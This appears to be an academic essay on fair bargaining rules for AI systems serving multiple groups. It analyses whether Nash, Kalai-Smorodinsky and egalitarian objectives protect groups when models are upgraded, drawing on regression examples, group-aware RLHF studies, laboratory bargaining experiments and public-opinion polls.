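Han and colleagues recommend KS partly because of individual monotonicity. They warn that a more expressive model may harm some groups under the Nash solution, and state that individual monotonicity guarantees that richer classes "weakly benefit all groups". But the axiom in their theorem protects a group from losing only if the other group's best result stays the same, and a richer class usually improves it. The square example in the first section shows that the broad claim is false for bargaining problems in general. The claim also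 fails in linear regression, one of the settings their theory covers.

Suppose we predict income from two unrelated features, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Apart from noise, income relative to the overall mean is 4x₁ + 3x₂ in group A and 4x₁ in group B. If the model may use only x₁, the predictor 4x₁ is best for both groups and reduces each group's average squared error by 16.

Now the developer adds x₂. A's possible reduction rises to 25, while B's stays at 16. The Pareto optimal predictors have the form 4x₁ + sx₂, with s between 0 and 3. They reduce A's error by 25 − (3 − s)² and B's by 16 − s². Relative improvement gives s = 4/3, where both groups get 8/9 of their possible reduction.

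| Objective | Reduction in error with x₁ only (A, B) | With x₁ and x₂ (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Relative improvement (KS) | (16, 16) | (22.2, 14.2) |
| Nash product | (16, 16) | (21.8, 14.6) |
| Minimax regret | (16, 16) | (22.8, 13.8) |
| Maximin explained variance | (16, 16) | (16, 16) |

B loses 11 percent of its improvement because the developer added a feature unrelated to B's income. The axiom covers only A here, since only B's best result stayed the same. B would have lost slightly less under the Nash product.

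Maximin explained variance avoids the loss in this example, and Han and colleagues suggest the egalitarian solution to anyone who cares most about strong monotonicity. But using maximin explained variance as a training objective doesn't guarantee strong monotonicity. Suppose instead that income is 3x₁ in group A and x₁ + x₂ in group B. Training with x₁ alone gives the predictor x₁, which reduces A's error by 5 and B's by 1. Training with both features gives x₁ + x₂, which reduces A's error by 4 and B's by 2, so A loses a fifth of its improvement.

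The objective maximizes the smallest reduction, but A can still get more than that, so it behaves like leximin. The strong guarantee holds for the rule that makes the reductions exactly equal. In this example, the only predictor in x₁ with equal reductions is the baseline, which reduces neither error. A shared predictor usually can't be made worse for one group alone, so the waste that the egalitarian guarantee requires may not be possible.

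The appendix to the census study includes a relevant comparison. Han and colleagues fitted both one-feature models and models with all four features, which can do everything the one-feature models can. They report how the ratio between the groups' possible reductions changed. Under KS, only the group whose ideal payoff grows by the larger factor is certain not to lose, so the change in this ratio shows which group has no such guarantee.

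| State and groups | Ratio with one feature | Ratio with four features | Group without a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, men to women | 1.90 (marital status) | 1.22 | men |
| California, white to non-white | 2.14 (age) | 1.14 | white workers |
| Hawaii, white to non-white | 3.48 (age) | 1.71 | white workers |
| North Dakota, men to women | 0.33 (education) | 0.53 | women |
| North Dakota, white to non-white | 0.10 (age) | 0.32 | non-white workers |

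In every case one group was unprotected, but it did not necessarily lose. For instance, if the extra features raised the possible reduction for non-white workers in North Dakota by 20 percent, those workers would have been worse off only if their common fraction fell from 57 to below 48 percent. Losses seem unlikely in most of these cases, because education and age probably help to predict both groups' incomes. But Han and colleagues used the comparison to show that the groups remain unequal with more features, and did not check whether any group's error rose.

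A developer might try to prevent losses by using the old model as the baseline for the new one, much like the floors discussed earlier. Han and colleagues allow an existing model as the baseline if it has a clear interpretation, but advise against one that already embodies a compromise between the groups, because a group satisfied with that compromise would have no reason to bargain. In the first regression example, the predictor 4x₁ is already the best possible for B, so with that baseline, calculating B's relative improvement would require dividing by zero.

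### Language models and the worst-off group

Language models usually learn people's preferences from their choices between pairs of responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict those choices, and the language model is trained to write responses with high predicted rewards. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much during this training. A single reward model for everybody tends to favor the majority's preferences.

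In 2024, Zhong and colleagues estimated a separate reward for each party and optimized a single model under Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian objectives, according to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026). MaxMin-RLHF, also from 2024, by Chakraborty and colleagues, uses a reward model for each group too and maximizes the lowest reward among the groups. In early 2025, *MPO* listed MaxMin-RLHF as one of two common approaches to diverse preferences.

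MaxMin-RLHF is closest to the Rawlsian rule in the table above, since it compares levels of reward and has no disagreement point. Its reward scale is hard to justify because people's choices reveal only differences between rewards. If we added 5 to all of a group's rewards, the reward model would predict the same choices, but the group would look better off and training would focus on another group. The size of the differences also depends on how consistently the group's members choose, so a group with noisy choices may seem to care less than it does.

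The reward model also needs enough data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested cases where the group with the lowest reward is also a small minority. In one task, GPT-2 wrote movie reviews for a majority that wanted them short and a minority that mainly wanted them positive. In another, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved math problems for a majority that preferred brief solutions and a minority that preferred detailed explanations. Formulas and trained scoring models stood in for the groups. The alternative method, SharedRep-RLHF, uses everyone's data to learn what the groups have in common. The scores below are for the minority.

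| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Math: MaxMin | Math: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

On the reviews, a model trained on the groups' true scores gave the minority 0.808. A rule meant to protect the worst-off group can therefore serve that group badly because the developer knows too little about what the group wants. Pooling the data helped most when the minority was small, though in the math task pooling did slightly worse than MaxMin when the minority's share was 20 percent. Each of the two tasks used one language model, so the results don't show whether the minority would gain or lose from a larger model.

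### Comparing each group with its own best result

To apply KS to a language model, a developer would also have to estimate each group's ideal payoff. *PAFO* (2026) does part of this for reward models. It trains one reward model on everybody's data, which mostly captures the majority's preferences, and then trains a separate copy further on each minority's data. The copies represent the best performance available for each group. But they only predict what people prefer, not how well a language model could satisfy those preferences.

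*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) compares each group's payoff with the payoff it would get from its best fixed lottery over responses. The paper defines distortion as the best payoff divided by the actual payoff. If the disagreement payoff is zero, this is 1 divided by the fraction of its best payoff that the group gets, which is the fraction KS equalizes across groups. The paper's method, GLHF, doesn't equalize these fractions, but it guarantees every group a minimum fraction.

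Two experiments tested GLHF, but neither trained a language model. The first used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. Under GLHF, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, or about 93 percent of its best result. Under Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which gives everyone the same lottery, it was 1.28, or about 78 percent. (NLHF is named after Nash's equilibrium concept, not his bargaining solution.) The second experiment used ratings of six language-model answers to one question. Part of GLHF's advantage comes from being able to give different groups different responses.

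The minimum it guarantees depends on how consistently people choose the response they prefer. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1. If people choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 73 percent of the time, each group gets at least 92 percent of its best result, given enough data. If they do so 99 percent of the time, the guarantee drops to about 43 percent, because when choices are nearly certain, you can tell which response someone prefers but not by how much. When more responses become available, a group's best result can't get worse, so the guaranteed amount doesn't fall, but the group's actual payoff still could. The experiments didn't test this, because they varied the number of comparisons but not the set of available responses.

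Distorted rewards alone can also shift a bargaining solution. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) considers two parties who must agree on a number x between 0 and 1. The first party's loss is x², the second's is (1 − x)², and each has a loss of 1 if they disagree. Nash and KS both pick ½. If we record the first party's loss as x⁴ instead, its ranking of outcomes stays the same, but the Nash solution moves to about 0.60 and KS to about 0.62, further from what that party wants. Scale invariance doesn't prevent this, because it covers only changes of zero point and unit. Gupta and colleagues point out that RLHF can introduce such distortions. A developer who retrains the reward models along with each new language model could therefore make a group worse off even if the new model's abilities were the same.

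### Evidence from larger models

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) comes closest to testing the Nash rule on language models of different sizes, though its players are training objectives instead of groups of people. Lu and Jiang trained models to solve math problems accurately, concisely and clearly, and compared nine ways of combining these objectives. One of them, Nash-MTL, applies the Nash solution to each training step, and its disagreement point is leaving the model unchanged. In theory, every objective should then gain a little at each step, as in the earlier case of many small upgrades with floors.

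In practice, Nash-MTL and seven other methods made a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters more concise and clear at the expense of accuracy, which fell from its peak. The ninth method failed to learn. On a Qwen3 model of similar size, seven of the nine methods improved all three objectives. Accuracy fell on all but one of the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the exception was another Qwen3 model. Model family seems to have mattered more than size.

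Lu and Jiang attribute the losses to what the combined score rewards. A small training step improves an objective if responses with a high combined score also tend to do well on that objective. Brevity is easy to learn, so it can dominate the score, and if short answers are more often wrong, accuracy falls. Nash-MTL is meant to prevent this, but its guarantee covers only the estimated effect of one small step on the training data, and accuracy fell on test problems over many steps. A model trained with a bargaining objective therefore may not reach the outcome the bargaining rule would select.

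These losses happened while a single model was being trained, so they don't show whether a group would do worse after the developer replaced a small model with a large one. No published study seems to have made that comparison for groups of users under a Nash, maximin or KS objective.

Existing data could at least show whether such losses occur. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) used data from LMArena, a website where people vote between two models' responses, and found that groups writing in languages other than English often disagreed with English speakers. The non-English groups favored Gemini 2.0 Flash much more than Opus 4 Thinking, although Opus was stronger overall. The two models come from different companies, so neither is an upgrade of the other. Comparing successive models from one developer in the same way would show which groups preferred the older one,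 but not whether the training objective was responsible.

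## Which guarantee gives groups reason to trust continued development?

A developer that adopts one of these rules makes the groups a promise about future upgrades. That promise gives a group reason to accept further development only if it rules out the losses the group fears and the group can tell whether the developer has kept it.

### Four promises

| Promise to each group | Rules that keep it | What a group needs to know to check it |
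|---|---|---|
| never worse off than with no agreement | Nash, KS, egalitarian, leximin | its own payoff, and what it would get without an agreement |
| never worse off than before the upgrade | egalitarian; the other three if the last agreement serves as a floor | its own payoff before and after |
| an equal share of every gain | egalitarian | every group's gain, on a common scale |
| an equal fraction of what is possible | KS | every group's payoff and ideal payoff |

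The first promise protects a group the least. If B gets 1 from the old assistant and 0 without an agreement, an upgrade could leave it with 0.01 and the developer would still have kept the promise. The Nash and KS solutions do better, giving each of n groups at least 1/n of its ideal payoff. The first promise also becomes harder to check over time, as B's payoff without an agreement becomes harder to estimate.

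B can check the second promise using only its own results. If the old model is still available, B can give both models the same requests and compare the answers. This check doesn't require a common scale, though the developer may need one to keep the promise.

A strongly monotonic rule prevents losses only when the upgrade is an expansion, so the developer could blame any loss on the retirement of an old model or on a change in B's fallback, and B would find that hard to dispute. A promise about B's actual results, whatever the cause, is easier to enforce. It also requires more of the developer, who has to keep the old behaviors available or replace them with something B likes as much.

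A guarantee of equal shares of every gain includes the second promise, provided the upgrade is an expansion. But B can't tell from its own results whether the shares are equal. It would need to know how much A gained, and A has a reason to understate its gain, since the rule gives more to a group that seems to have gained less.

The fourth promise is the hardest to check, because ideal payoffs depend on behaviors that nobody may have tried. A group can also lose even when the developer keeps this promise. In the first section's example, an upgrade that only A valued moved KS from (1, 1) to (1.33, 0.67). Each group then got two thirds of its ideal payoff, as promised, but B's payoff fell by a third.

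Groups could check the last two promises only if developers published much more than they do now. In March 2026, 76 percent of US adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that businesses weren't doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, and 12 percent said they were doing enough.

### The incentive to obstruct

If an upgrade may hurt a group, the group has a reason to prevent it. *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Kalai and Samet, 1985) shows that if players care only about their own utility and can control how much they cooperate, monotonicity is both necessary and sufficient for full cooperation. The paper extends Kalai's proportional solutions to games with any number of players, in which smaller coalitions can also cooperate without the rest. Given some weak additional axioms, the extended solutions are the only monotonic ones.

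Suppose there are two groups, and each contributes something that makes more behaviors possible, such as feedback from its users. Each can shrink the feasible set by withholding some of its contribution. Neither group gains by withholding if the bargaining rule is strongly monotonic. Under any other rule, some group does better with some smaller set, and it will withhold if doing so would produce that set.

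In the KS example above, B would refuse to give feedback that helped the developer add A's new behavior. It would even give up any amount less than a third of its payoff to stop the upgrade. Chen and Maskin made the same point about bargainers who can damage each other's production.

But a group with no reason to obstruct development may still have no reason to help with it. Under the egalitarian solution, both groups stay at (1, 1) in this example. If A had to give up 0.1 to develop the new behavior, it would do so under KS, where it gains 0.33, but not under the egalitarian solution, where it gains nothing. Here the egalitarian solution removes A's reason to invest along with B's reason to obstruct. This conflict disappears when an upgrade raises the highest equal gain. In the example where B lost a third under the Nash solution, the egalitarian solution rises from 0.67 to 0.80 for both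 groups, so each would give up as much as 0.13 to get the upgrade.

The theorem also assumes that the players control what is possible, but users of a shared assistant have less control. They can withhold data, switch to a competitor or campaign for restrictions, but the developer may be able to go ahead without them. A group that can't obstruct development might still deserve a guarantee, but the argument for it would have to be about fairness.

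### When might a loss be acceptable?

One objection to ruling out losses is that some groups have more than they should. In the example from Luce and Raiffa, KS gave A only ⅓ because of a limitation in the old assistant. If B were promised that it would never lose, A would stay at ⅓ after the limitation was gone.

This objection applies to floors more than to the egalitarian solution, which picks (½, ½) with both assistants and so never gives B the advantage. But the egalitarian solution does not remove advantages that come from the disagreement point. Suppose the groups can share a total of 1, and without an agreement A gets 0 and B gets 0.4, perhaps because B's members can afford a good alternative. The egalitarian solution is then (0.3, 0.7), and if the total grows to 10, it becomes (4.8, 5.2). The gap stays at 0.4 but is a much smaller share of the total. A developer that considers the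 initial gap unfair could correct it once, before making any promise about later upgrades.

A ban on losses can also block large gains for others, as when a floor let A veto a gain of 999 for B to avoid losing 0.01. The developer could allow small losses instead, but how much a group can lose in total depends on the baseline. If each upgrade may lower a group's current payoff by 5 percent, twenty upgrades could reduce it by 64 percent. Measuring the 5 percent from the group's best payoff so far would cap the total loss at 5 percent of that best payoff, however many upgrades there are. The upgrade that A vetoed would have lowered its payoff by only 0.5 percent, so either rule would have allowed it.

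A group's losses may not matter much if later upgrades make up for them, but losses average out only if upgrades favor different groups in turn. After the upgrade that moved KS to (1.33, 0.67), suppose the next one adds a behavior worth 0 to A and 2 to B. The ideal payoffs are then equal again, and KS returns to (1, 1). If the next upgrade adds a behavior worth 4 to A and 0 to B instead, KS moves to (2.29, 0.57), and B loses again. A small group that developers rarely think about can't count on later upgrades favoring it.

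Economists have long made the same argument about growth. John Hicks wrote in 1941 that if a society keeps making its economy more efficient, there is a strong probability that almost everyone will eventually be better off, even if some people lose along the way. W. M. Corden later called this view Hicksian optimism. Hicks admitted that this optimism might require "more patience, perhaps, than we ought to ask."

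In *Does dynamic market competition with technological innovation leave no one behind?*, Xu and Yoshihara (2019) tested the idea with a model in which the same people live through a long period of growth. Technology and resources never get worse, and each person's own resources end up larger than at the start. Xu and Yoshihara allowed temporary losses and required only that everyone eventually be at least as well off as at the start. They proved that no rule can guarantee this if it is always Pareto optimal and never gives people less than they could get from their own resources. Competitive markets meet both conditions, so they can't guarantee it either.

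Suppose groups A and B initially share a total of 1 and get nothing without an agreement. Growth then raises the total to 1.2, and it also raises what each group could get alone, either to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B or the reverse. In the first case, A won't accept less than 0.9, so B gets at most 0.3. In the second, A gets at most 0.3. The first agreement can therefore ensure that neither group ends up worse off only if it gives each of them at most 0.3, which wastes 0.4 of the initial total.

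If the groups knew the first future was coming, they could avoid this by starting at (0.7, 0.3) and moving to (0.9, 0.3). Xu and Yoshihara (2025) make the same point about their newer model, which compares later generations with the first one instead of following the same people. The impossibility arises because one starting point can lead to different kinds of growth, which they consider the realistic case. That seems realistic for AI too, since few people can predict which abilities will improve next.

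They also discuss redistribution as a remedy. If A and B had started at (0.5, 0.5), the developer could keep B at 0.5 in the first future. But A would then get 0.7, less than the 0.9 it could get alone, so this works only if A can't leave.

Xu and Yoshihara's theorem shows that these rules can't guarantee that everyone eventually benefits. This is weaker than their own description of the result, which is that markets with technological progress unavoidably leave some people behind. The theorem doesn't establish how often someone loses, so Hicks could still be right that nearly everyone usually gains. It also depends on fallbacks that grow unequally. If both groups still got nothing without an agreement, the egalitarian solution would move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.6).

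### What people agree to in experiments

Experiments contradict the theory's assumptions that nobody accepts less than their disagreement payoff and that people are content with any agreement that gives them more.

Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, had 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo bargain in pairs over 150 imaginary hens, whose eggs they sold for real money. Each pair had five minutes to agree and could chat and make unlimited offers. The twelve versions of the game differed in how many eggs each person's hens laid, how many hens each person got without an agreement, and whether one of them paid a tax on earnings above some limit. About 86 percent of pairs reached an agreement, and 99 percent of the agreements used all the hens.

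Scale invariance clearly failed. When one person's hens laid twice as many eggs, that person usually got fewer hens, often 50 of the 150, which made both people's earnings equal. People compared their earnings, which the egalitarian solution requires but Nash and KS do not.

Many participants also accepted less than their disagreement payoff, the amount they would have received by refusing. In five versions of the game, the two people could earn equal amounts only if one of them did this. When that person had to give up 17 percent of their disagreement payoff, 32 percent of agreements still gave both people equal earnings. That share was about 19 percent when the sacrifice was 44 percent, and zero when it was 62 percent.

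Other participants refused agreements that would have made them better off. In 64 percent of the pairs that failed to agree, the person with the worse fallback would not accept less than the other, even when the first offer was better than no agreement. This may be the most important finding for a developer, because a group that gains a little from an upgrade may still reject it if another group gains a lot. A promise that the group won't lose may therefore not be enough.

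The experiment used the tax to test monotonicity. In two versions of the game, a 66 percent tax ruled out agreements that pairs had commonly reached without it, which lowered the taxed person's earnings by about 11 units. For comparison, equal earnings in the game were often 100 units each. This supports individual monotonicity, because removing options that were good for one person lowered that person's payoff.

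But the other person earned about 10 units more. If we think of lifting the tax as an upgrade, it expands one person's options and reduces what the other gets, which strong monotonicity forbids. A's new ability hurts B in the same way under KS. The evidence for the second person's loss is less certain, though. When Navarro and Veszteg repeated the experiment with 84 new participants and tokens instead of hens, the corresponding difference was 7.5 units and not statistically significant.

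They also compared the agreements with the predictions of several rules.

| Rule | Average distance from the agreements | Agreements that match it |
|---|---|---|
| Deal-me-out | 11.7 | 43% |
| Egalitarian (equal gains) | 15.2 | 24% |
| KS | 17.3 | 13% |
| Nash | 17.3 | 28% |
| Equal earnings | 20.6 | 46% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because the rules sometimes agree. Deal-me-out gives both people equal earnings unless one of them would do better without an agreement. In that case, that person gets their disagreement payoff and the other gets the rest. With two people, no one loses from an expansion under this rule either. The highest equal payoff cannot fall, and while one person is held at their disagreement payoff, the amount left for the other cannot fall.

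A second experiment tested directly whether people lose when more deals become possible. In *Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints: Nash vs. Kalai in the Laboratory*, Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello (2021) had buyers and sellers negotiate how much the seller would produce and how many tokens the buyer would pay. Giving the buyer more tokens expanded the set of feasible deals while the disagreement payoffs stayed at zero. Each of the 15 sessions had ten students and 30 rounds of up to two minutes.

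The table shows the buyer's average gain. The KS figures follow from the experiment's utility functions, and the others are from the paper.

| Buyer's tokens | Nash | KS | Egalitarian | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 54.4 | 56.9 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| 60 | 58.2 | 60.0 | 41.7 | 42.1 |
| 315 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.1 |

Buyers with 315 tokens gained more than buyers with 60, although Nash and KS both predict that they would gain less. The results were close to the egalitarian solution throughout. They would fit the Nash solution only if buyers had 15 percent of the bargaining power with 30 tokens, 31 percent with 60, and half with 315.

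This experiment compares the Nash solution with Kalai's proportional solution, which here is the egalitarian one. Duffy and colleagues left KS out because it responds to the buyer's tokens much as Nash does. The experiment is therefore evidence against KS as well, although Steinerberger reads it as support for KS.

Sharing equally reduced the total gain. With 30 tokens, pairs gained an average of 53 units in total, compared with 74 under the Nash solution. They also didn't start out wanting to share equally. Buyers who made the first offer asked for a share about 9 percentage points larger than the one they ended up with.

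It is less clear that the participants cared about monotonicity, because they may simply have settled on equal gains, which are also monotonic. And people don't always choose equality when it reduces the total. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining*, let pairs choose from two or three fixed contracts. According to Duffy and colleagues, a substantial proportion preferred an unequal contract with a larger total to an equal one that was also Pareto optimal.

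None of these experiments shows how people react when an upgrade takes away something they already had. In the token experiment, each participant had only one level of tokens. In Paris and Tokyo, participants played several versions of the game but always with a new partner, so no pair had an earlier agreement to defend. A group that has used an assistant for years may object to a loss much more strongly than a student who never had the better deal.

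### Who expects to gain from AI?

In surveys, many people say they expect AI to benefit others more than themselves. These surveys do not test bargaining rules, because their questions cover AI's effects on jobs and society in general rather than how a shared assistant should behave. Many of the losses people fear would also come from a worse fallback, such as losing a job, rather than from a bad compromise.

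In June 2026, Ipsos surveyed 1,533 US workers for the Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports that 51 percent believed widespread use of AI at work would only or mostly benefit business owners and executives, while 6 percent thought workers would benefit most. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) gives the margin of error as 2.7 percentage points. Common Dreams reports that about 40 percent of those earning at least $100,000 a year expected AI to make their jobs better and easier, more than twice the share among those earning less than $50,000.

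Americans in general expressed similar doubts in an Economist/YouGov poll in May. Sixty-four percent considered it unlikely that AI would create economic gains that benefit everyone, and only 8 percent considered it very likely (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

Most Americans would also like development to slow down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64 percent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

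These figures are weak evidence that people oppose progress when they expect to lose from it. They come from different surveys, so they don't show whether the people who expect to lose are the ones who want to slow down. People also have other reasons for wanting to slow AI down. In the October poll, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. A guarantee about payoffs would not reassure someone whose main worry is that nobody will be able to control AI.

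Attitudes are more positive in much of the world. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that 59 percent of respondents worldwide saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products in 2025, up from 55 percent a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compares more than 30 countries and finds that people in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic about AI and trust their own governments the most to regulate it. North Americans and Europeans expect less from AI and are more skeptical. Expecting to benefit may make people trust institutions more, or people may be optimistic because they already trust the institutions that will distribute the gains. If the second explanation is right, a guarantee that people can check for themselves would matter most where trust is low.
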